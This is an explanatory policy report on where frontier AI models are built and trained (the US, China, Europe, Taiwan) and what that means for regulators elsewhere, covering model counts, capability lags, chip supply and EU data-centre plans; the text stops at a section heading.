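# Where Frontier AI Is Built and What That Means for Regulators Elsewhere

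## What does it mean to build AI in one place and regulate it in another?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing software, answering legal questions or reading a chart, and other companies can build it into their products. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, uses "general-purpose AI model" as a legal category. A few companies, most of them American and some Chinese, develop frontier models, which people use in nearly every country. Most governments that write safety rules for frontier AI therefore write them for developers who work in another country, under its law.

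Regulators have long handled imported cars, medicines and aircraft, and some of what they learned applies to AI. But AI models cross borders in less familiar ways. A user can receive a model's output from a server in a third country, and the developer can change the model overnight without shipping anything. Some models circulate as files that nobody can take back. What a regulator can see and do depends on how developers build and distribute a model.

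### Training a model and running it

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They pass huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network gets something wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has the finished weights has the model.

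The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main phases of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward good answers, which takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

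Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. Inference happens every time someone asks the model a question, and it can happen anywhere with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer. A company could train a model in Iowa and run it in Ireland for a customer in Kenya.

Customers rarely use an AI model on its own. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Often one company makes the model and another makes the system, so a regulator may find that the system's maker is in its own country but the model's maker is on another continent.

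Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often count a stock of chips in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and measure a training run by the number of calculations it took. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. But a model trained with more compute can be less capable. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took more than seven times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of capabilities (150 against 147). Epoch marks both compute figures as speculative, but the example is a reason to be wary of defining frontier AI in law by compute alone, especially as recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from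 extra compute at the time of use.

### Servers and downloads

Most leading American developers do not release their models' weights. Users send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call on another's. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, replace the model or close an account.

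With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release its new Kimi model this way, so that companies and governments could customise it and run it on their own systems. They can then keep sensitive data on those systems, and the developer cannot cut off their access. But the developer also cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models, such as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, come with a licence that restricts their use, but people can still run the model if they break the licence.

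Developers use a third group of models only inside the company, either before release or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment.

| How the developer provides the model | Who holds the weights | What people outside the company can do | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | The developer | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer discloses | Change, release or retire the model |
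| Access through servers | The developer | Send requests, build products, test the model from outside | Monitor use, change the model, withdraw it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Run, alter and test the model on their own machines | Publish a new version, but not recall the old one |

In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's 40 members rated a developer's ability to limit misuse of a closed model as the highest available "but currently insufficient", and of an open-weight model as "almost none". Open weights let a distant regulator's experts test a model for as long as they like without asking permission, but they also leave the regulator with no company that can switch the model off. The experts still cannot reconstruct how the developer made the model, because the weights do not come with the training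 data.

Capabilities can also spread without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This works even when the teacher is a closed model, because it requires only the teacher's outputs. Distillation can help other developers get closer to the frontier, though it cannot advance the frontier itself.

### Five meanings of "where"

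When someone says that a model "was built in" a country, they may mean any of the following:

- the country where the developer, or its parent company, has its headquarters;
- the places where its researchers work;
- the location of the data centre that trained the model;
- the home country of the company that owns or operates that data centre;
- the country where people use the model, which strictly speaking is not a place of building, though customers there may do much of the work of turning a model into a product.

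A small company may have its headquarters, owner and staff all in one country. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is harder to place. Quartz describes it as a London-headquartered laboratory that belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Alphabet created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had acquired in 2014, with Google Brain, a research group that had worked inside Google since 2011. Some of its staff work outside London, and it has advertised for a product manager in Mountain View, California, and an engineer in Zurich to work on the safety of Gemini.

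Epoch AI's data show how much a model's assigned country depends on the rule used to assign it. Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models lists the Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but the same page's headline finding is that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Gemini 3 Pro, which outscored GPT-5.2 in that comparison, fits this finding only if an American parent company is enough to make a model American. Epoch's count of large models by country uses a different rule, assigning an international organisation's models to the country of its headquarters, and Epoch warns that this may understate other countries' contributions. This rule places Google DeepMind's models in the United Kingdom if the organisation is the London laboratory, and in the United States if it is Alphabet, which is based in California. Our World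 in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch's data and describes the country as the location of the authors' primary organisation, which leaves the same choice open.

I would not call any of these rules wrong, but a reader should ask which one lies behind a national ranking.

The rankings also don't cover the third meaning, the data centre. The guide to Epoch AI's database has fields for a developer's country, its chips, and the length and power draw of a training run, but none for the run's location. Developers may train on their own machines or rented ones, and a single run can use more than one site.

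Location and ownership give governments different legal claims. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A data centre in one country run by a company from another can fall under both.

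Companies from one country often operate data centres in another. In a sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Still, it shows that a government that pays for a data centre at home may not be the only one with a claim to it. Having a claim also doesn't guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

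### Hosts, receivers and their regulators

A host jurisdiction is the country or state where a developer is based and whose authorities have direct power over it. A receiving jurisdiction is a country or region where a model is used or has effects but was not developed. The terms apply to one model at a time, so the same place can be a host for one model and a receiver of another. France hosts Mistral AI, whose models trail the frontier, and receives models from OpenAI. Google DeepMind arguably has two hosts, since British authorities have power over its London headquarters and American authorities have power over its parent company.

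The phrase "has effects" covers more than sales. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money platforms. The victims' government has to deal with the harm even if the AI's developer does no business there.

A regional regulator is an authority responsible for one part of the world, such as an EU body, a national agency or a US state. Some regulate AI in general and deal with the model's developer, whatever customers use the model for. A sectoral authority regulates one field, such as aviation, medicines or banking. It usually encounters AI as part of a product, such as a medical device or a bank's credit software, and deals with the company that wants approval for that product. Its officials may know a lot about how the product can hurt people but very little about the model inside it.

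### What distance does to a regulator

Regulatory capacity is a regulator's legal powers, information and expertise, plus its leverage, meaning its ability to make a developer comply. Distance can weaken each of them:

- Legal power: a regulator's law may cover the use of a model at home, but its inspectors cannot simply walk into an office or data centre abroad.
- Information: it learns about training and internal tests mainly from what the developer chooses, or is bound, to disclose.
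- Expertise: people who have built and tested frontier models tend to work near the developers, so a distant regulator has fewer of them to hire.
- Leverage: a developer that earns little in a region can withhold a product there instead of changing it.

Distance is only part of the problem. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and it made no exception for the governments of host countries. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aeronautics, where independent assessment is standard. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Developers' internal use of their models is even harder to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little, and the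 gap matters more as developers use their best models to help build the next ones.

A host government's courts and officials can reach the developer, so it can demand information it has not been given. Europe mostly lacks that option. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) treated the ability to monitor frontier development and leverage as separate parts of preparedness, and judged Europe weak on both. The distinction is useful because a regulator may understand a model well but be unable to change it, or be able to ban a model it does not understand.

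### An assistant for air traffic controllers

Suppose that a European supplier of air traffic control equipment builds an assistant for controllers, the people who keep aircraft safely apart. The assistant summarises weather reports and notices about closed runways, and suggests wording for routine messages. It relies on an American company's model, which the supplier reaches through an API. The case is hypothetical, but the facts about such a product would be scattered roughly like this:

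- The American developer knows what data went into the model, how post-training shaped its answers and what the company's own tests found. It also knows when it plans to change or retire the model.
- The data centre's operator, which may be the developer or a cloud company, knows where the model runs and when the service fails.
- The European supplier knows what instructions, documents and filters it has added, and how the assistant did in its own tests. About the model underneath, it knows what the developer has told it and what it can find out by testing.
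- The air navigation service provider, the organisation that employs the controllers, knows how they use the assistant on a busy shift and which suggestions they have had to correct.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the national aviation authorities know the hazards and the safety rules, and hold whatever evidence the supplier has given them.
- Europe's general AI regulators hold what the developer has disclosed about the model, which may not mention aviation at all.
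- American authorities may hold other test results that the developer has shared only with them.

Suppose the developer updates the model. It knows immediately what it changed. The supplier finds out if it receives a notice or happens to rerun its tests, and the controllers find out if the suggestions start to look different. EASA finds out once one of them reports the change.

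## Where is frontier AI built today?

An air traffic control supplier that wanted the most capable AI model available today would almost certainly have to rent it from an American company. Chinese companies sell or give away models that are some months behind, and European companies have mostly been further behind. How large the American lead appears depends on what one counts, and published counts differ in date, method and what they leave out.

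### Counting models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a widely quoted count of notable AI models in its yearly AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, 8 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

Epoch AI's researchers pick "notable" models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations, so a notable model isn't necessarily a frontier model. Stanford HAI then assigns a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author who worked at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

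Some reports give 50 American and 30 Chinese models instead. These figures come from the first edition of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which used a copy of Epoch's database from 12 February 2026. The revised edition used a copy from 22 April. Epoch keeps adding models to the database, including older ones, but additions can't fully explain the changes, because the total for 2025 rose by 7 between the editions, from 95 to 102, while the American count rose by 9. Epoch must also have changed the country labels on some models or replaced some models with others. The ratio of American to Chinese models barely changed, so the choice of edition matters little for the comparison, but anyone who quotes the counts should give the date of the copy.

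I would be more careful with the British figure. Google, including Google DeepMind, made 14 of the notable models of 2025, yet the United Kingdom is credited with only one. That seems inconsistent with a rule based on where authors work, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain's count is much higher in Epoch AI's running total of large models since 2019, which by September 2025 stood at 320 for the United States, 169 for China, 45 for the European Union and 42 for the United Kingdom.

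OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba made 45 of the 102 notable models of 2025. Companies working without academic partners made 93 of the 102, and universities on their own made two.

### Comparing the best models

Counting models gives a minor model the same weight as a record-breaking one. Epoch AI's capabilities index instead combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Based on this index, Epoch found that every frontier model since 2023 is American. It also found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

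The lag is roughly the time a Chinese developer takes to match an American model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April of that year (144.9). The scores have margins of error of several points, so the lag is not exact to the month.

Epoch's comparison ends in December 2025. The newer estimates don't agree, but most are in the same region:

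- In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics.
- In July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see.
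- In late November 2026 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

I give CAISI's estimate the most weight. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but two of its tests used questions that it or others had kept private. Training on test answers often inflates a model's scores, and developers could not have done that with these questions. The Kimi K3 ranking covers only one skill. CAISI also compared Kimi K3 with American models across several fields, but it called the comparison preliminary, and its estimate of the model's skill at cyberattacks came from a single test with 41 tasks. Seven or eight months still seems a fair central estimate of the lag for Chinese models in general, though a particular model may do much better at a particular task.

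Stanford HAI seems to contradict this. It concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The percentage comes from scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

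Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so the gap between two scores is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. A 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. This small lead is compatible with an eight-month lag on harder work, because many questions people ask chatbots don't need the most capable model.

A lag in months also does not show how much one country's models depend on another's. The December 2026 essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get from the United States, for example by distilling American models or using smuggled chips. All these comparisons also leave out models that developers keep for internal use, so they measure the gap between products,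 which may differ from the gap between laboratories.

### Europe's position

Negele and colleagues put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Their review covered material up to November 2025, so it does not include 2026 releases.

Epoch AI's scores for France's Mistral give a rough check. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, about level with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 (134.1). That is a lag of six to seven months, at the short end of the range. But Epoch gives Mistral's score a wide margin of error, from 124.9 to 136.5. At the bottom of that margin, the model would rank just below the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and the lag would be more than two years.

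When Mistral released the model, OpenAI's o3 already had a score of 146.8, which put it further ahead of Mistral's model than Mistral's model was ahead of the original GPT-4.

Europe looks stronger if one includes Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest scores on the index at the end of 2025. Because Britain has left the EU, this helps British regulators much more than EU regulators.

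### Who owns the chips, and where they are

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch adds up the chips that large buyers have acquired since 2022, using company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. The total doesn't include every owner, and Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by their rated top speeds, which are only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip does.

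Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. One example is Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI lists its owner as SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and its user as Anthropic, a competitor.

Customs records give a better idea of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72% covers chips on American soil, whoever owns them. It is close to the 71% above only by coincidence, since that figure covers chips that five American companies own, wherever they are.

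China's share is especially uncertain because of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, but its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Negele and colleagues put Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%. The figure comes from a limited sample of known facilities, and such samples have gaps. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch's data on large AI clusters, it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China discloses little. Europe's true share would be below 5% if the sample misses many Chinese sites, and higher if it misses European ones. Only very large errors would change the basic picture that Europe hosts a small share of the world's AI compute.

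Counts of data centres are less useful, because a data centre can be a modest server hall or a site that trains frontier models. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. But in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

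Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates it. The researchers used satellite images to follow construction and judge when each building began operating. The signs of operation were coloured smears left in the images by spinning cooling-tower fans and, in one case, cars parked in front. They estimated power from the cooling equipment, then combined this with company statements and the likely type of chip.

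By this method, Horinger had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest at that time was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is about as large as the world's largest site was two years earlier.

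The 7% figure compares single sites. China could have more compute spread across smaller data centres, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. So I would take the figure as evidence of how large a training run Chinese developers can easily do in one place. The customs-based shares are the better source for national totals, and they show a gap of about seven to one.

### One manufacturer in Taiwan

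American companies design most AI chips but don't make them. Stanford HAI found that chips from Nvidia, the largest designer, supply more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025, but the supply chain still depends on Taiwan.

The dependence covers more than one step. Epoch AI tracks the supply of AI chips by following the silicon wafers that become processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the memory itself. The wafers and packaging it tracks come from TSMC.

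Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China is also vulnerable to disruption in Taiwan. The same researchers modelled a break in supply and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor trade.

Taiwan is critical to frontier AI, although it hosts no frontier developer. An interruption at TSMC could slow every leading laboratory, but Taiwan's authorities know no more than those of other receiving jurisdictions about how a laboratory trains its models.

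### Data centres abroad

Governments that want more control over AI often pay for data centres at home. Richardson and colleagues studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States to test how much control those governments get. They searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024 and found them in 123. They first asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked the sources by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, and used the money invested as a stand-in for computing power, since few projects disclose their chips.

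The American share of the investment was 48% overall and 56% among projects that reportedly involved AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the investment overall and almost none of it in AI projects, though the researchers think they undercounted Chinese compute. Excluding Chinese companies, operators from the host country accounted for only 11%.

About three quarters of the investment with a known operator was in projects run by American companies. The American share of all investment would be as high as 84% if American companies also ran every project without an identified operator. Of the investment linked to American or Chinese operators, all was American-run in 26 countries and all was Chinese-run in eight. These shares include announced projects that developers may never build, as well as working machines.

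A 2024 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, instead groups countries by the graphics processors (the main type of AI chip) that the large public cloud companies had installed there. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to training advanced models, those in the "Compute South" have chips better suited to running models that are already trained, and many other countries have neither. The census covers only chips that customers can rent through a public cloud, so it misses those that companies or governments keep for themselves.

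Richardson and colleagues point out that the census considers only territory and no other grounds for jurisdiction. The two studies are more useful together. A country may belong to the Compute North because an American cloud company has installed powerful chips there, in which case both that country and the United States can claim jurisdiction over the site. But neither government gains power over a model's developer merely because the developer rents chips there.

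### How the ranking changes with the measure

China ranks first in a broader count of models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, also uses Epoch's data but includes 164 models from 2025, 79 released by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. The paper calls them all frontier models, but with 164 in a year it must be using the term much more loosely than Epoch's comparison of capabilities does.

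Chinese models also lead in use among open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025, and that the gap had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models, measure use more directly. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there and American developers' models for 33%. But these figures exclude what people type into ChatGPT and requests that businesses send directly to a developer.

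| Measure | Period | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 2 |
| Models in the broader count | Released in 2025 | 68 | 79 | At most 17 |
| Lag behind the most capable model | To late 2025 | None | 7 months on average | 6 to 12 months |
| Location of AI compute | Since 2022 for the US and China | 72% | About 10% | About 5% (separate estimate) |
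| Activity on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 33% | 66% | About 1% at most |

AI development is also more concentrated by country than by company. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of participants' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. For developers of the models in its broader count, *Artificial Intelligence* gives a score of about 490 in 2025, equivalent to 20 equally productive developers. For countries, the score was about 5,500 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. The 2026 figure is provisional because it rests on only 23 models released up to July, but the 2025 shares still give a score of about 4,000. A regulator in a receiving jurisdiction may therefore have to deal with 20 developers but only two host governments.

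The right measure depends on what a regulator needs to know. The capability index is the best guide to where a dangerous new capability is likely to appear first, and it indicates the United States. To learn which models local software companies are building into their products, a regulator should look at usage. It may well find that many are Chinese models running on the companies' own machines.

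## How likely is frontier AI development to move elsewhere?

The most capable models will probably still come from American companies in two years, and more likely than not in five. Data centres move more easily than companies do, and governments in Europe and the Gulf are already planning large ones. Regulators outside the United States may therefore host more of the machines without gaining much power over the developers. China has the best chance of producing a new leader, but it is short of chips.

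### What holds development in place

Training costs keep rising. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. A company that can afford to match today's best model may not be able to afford to match the next one. Cheaper training methods or slower growth at the frontier would lower this barrier. Slower growth is plausible because, as Epoch AI points out, continued scaling would require the world to build AI compute even faster, when capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

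Much of this capital is private and American. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In December 2025, McGuire estimated that American cloud companies' investment in AI data centres was seven times that of their Chinese competitors.

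Investors could change their minds, though. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than they generated in cash from operations. S&P Global (2026) expects the investment cycle to turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. This had not happened by late October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity.

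A crash would slow the American companies but might not help anyone overtake them. It would also hurt Europe's planned data centres, which may need American cloud companies as customers. China might gain more, since its state already subsidises chipmakers.

Since October 2022, the US government has protected its companies' advantage in chips by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The US and its allies also restrict exports to China of the machines that make these chips. Friendly countries are limited more by supply, because chipmakers are already working at close to full capacity and one country's extra chips mostly come out of another's share. Looser export controls or a Chinese breakthrough in chip manufacturing would weaken the American position.

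Electricity is a weaker point for the United States. Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fulfil for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. McGuire rates China as equal or superior to the United States in generating electricity. Europe is worse placed than the United States because its electricity is significantly more expensive, according to Negele and colleagues. The longer American companies wait for power and permits at home, the more they will want to build abroad, though they would still own or rent the facilities.

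Researchers tend to go where other good researchers, chips and high salaries already are. The EU trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, but Negele and colleagues found that little of the top talent works in Europe. The American cluster depends partly on immigration, and Stanford HAI's 2026 index reported a steep fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. This fall is a warning sign, but it would weaken the cluster slowly because the researchers who came earlier are mostly still there, whereas departures of whole teams would matter much sooner.

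A developer with the best model can charge more for it and spend the income on chips and staff, which helps pay for the next model. Cheap open-weight models reduce that income, because customers who are happy with a model eight months behind the frontier won't pay extra for the latest one. Chinese models' large share of activity on OpenRouter suggests that many software developers already see no need to pay extra.

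AI may now be widening the lead. Developers use their best models internally to write code and run experiments, so the company that is ahead may also improve fastest. If this effect is strong, an eight-month lag could grow even if the followers work as hard as before. The effect would be weaker if discoveries spread quickly through publications, departing staff or distillation. It would also be weaker if research depended mainly on having enough chips for experiments, but that would still favour the United States.

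### Can China make enough chips?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million).

The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Without enough HBM, a fast processor sits idle. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

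Epoch AI's researchers then estimated what Huawei could do with Chinese-made HBM alone:

- They took an outside estimate of how many silicon wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to HBM. It rises from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028.
- They assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus a small supply from another company, XMC.
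- They converted the memory into finished chips, allowing five months for manufacturing.

The result for 2028 is about 1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

The 4% and 1% figures count different chips, so they don't show a decline. The 4% includes 750,000 chips that use slower memory instead of HBM and about 510,000 that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, while the 1% excludes both groups. If one counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Huawei is catching up on this measure, but very slowly and from almost nothing.

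Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under more generous assumptions. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

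McGuire's estimates are similar. Even assuming very high production, he expected Huawei to make 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the two forecasts are not fully independent, because both rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans for future chips. McGuire also argues for keeping the export controls, and low forecasts for Huawei support that argument.

In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap and that the best had a third of the speed of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's newer comparison puts the gap at about sevenfold. The figures differ partly because the older one is for 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise.

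Software is another obstacle. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. More recently, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run. This could improve if export controls push more Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, because they will find more faults for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI sees the start of such a cycle, but Chinese developers still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

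### Could China lead with fewer chips?

China's record so far is a good reason not to treat chip forecasts as forecasts of AI capability. Its developers are perhaps seven or eight months behind, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, so a national total is a poor guide to how much one determined developer could assemble.

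Chinese developers also use American chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Blablová and Rahman. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than those it had previously approved. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that its own chipmakers couldn't produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029. The rules at that time also let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud. US government decisions could therefore change China's supply of computing power over the next two years more than anything Huawei does.

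Efficient training is more likely to keep China close to the United States than to put it ahead. If a Chinese developer publishes a more efficient method, American developers can use it too, and they have more chips to use it on. Open-weight models attract users quickly, but competitors can also download and study them. To take a lasting lead, a Chinese developer would need a method it could keep secret, or one for which extra chips made little difference.

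China is quite likely to take the lead in some particular AI skill. It could also take the lead across most fields, but that would be much harder without more chips.

### Europe's building programme

The EU is trying to build both models and data centres. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge gives the winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, for one year to build one model. The model must have the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The winning group, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open model for all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

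The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the most advanced systems, but a developer can build a model that large without enough compute to train it well. EuroHPC's rules for new sites imply that its most powerful existing sites have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each. Even if all 12 of its supercomputers were that large, 2.5% of the total would be only 7,500 processors. EUROPA may produce a very useful model for European languages, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier with that much compute.

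The AI gigafactories are a much bigger plan. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced processors each and three with at least 100,000. The EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, DW reports. The total is about $34 billion, and the five American companies are on course to spend that much every 15 days in 2026. At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would hold 600,000 processors, about a tenth of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

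Much of the public money is also uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. Private partners must finance construction themselves, and the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running.

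The timetable for Europe's AI gigafactories has already slipped. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026, with selection in early 2027 and the first operations within 18 months after that. EuroHPC JU's newer *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for one part of the programme until 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished their budgets. The sites are therefore unlikely to be running before the second half of 2028.

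That may be too late. The next one to two years could be decisive, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), which summarises the views of more than 100 experts in July 2026. The experts named computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities. Some also recommended a few risky bets, including on alternative approaches to AI. Betting on an alternative approach seems to be Europe's best chance of hosting a frontier developer, because it might require fewer chips.

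Even a successful gigafactory may not give European authorities much control. The tender lets large cloud companies from outside Europe act as main customers, and they may run their share of the capacity without meeting all of the site's sovereignty conditions. The processors will probably be American, since the Commission has, according to CDE Almería, signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supply.

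### Machines in the Gulf

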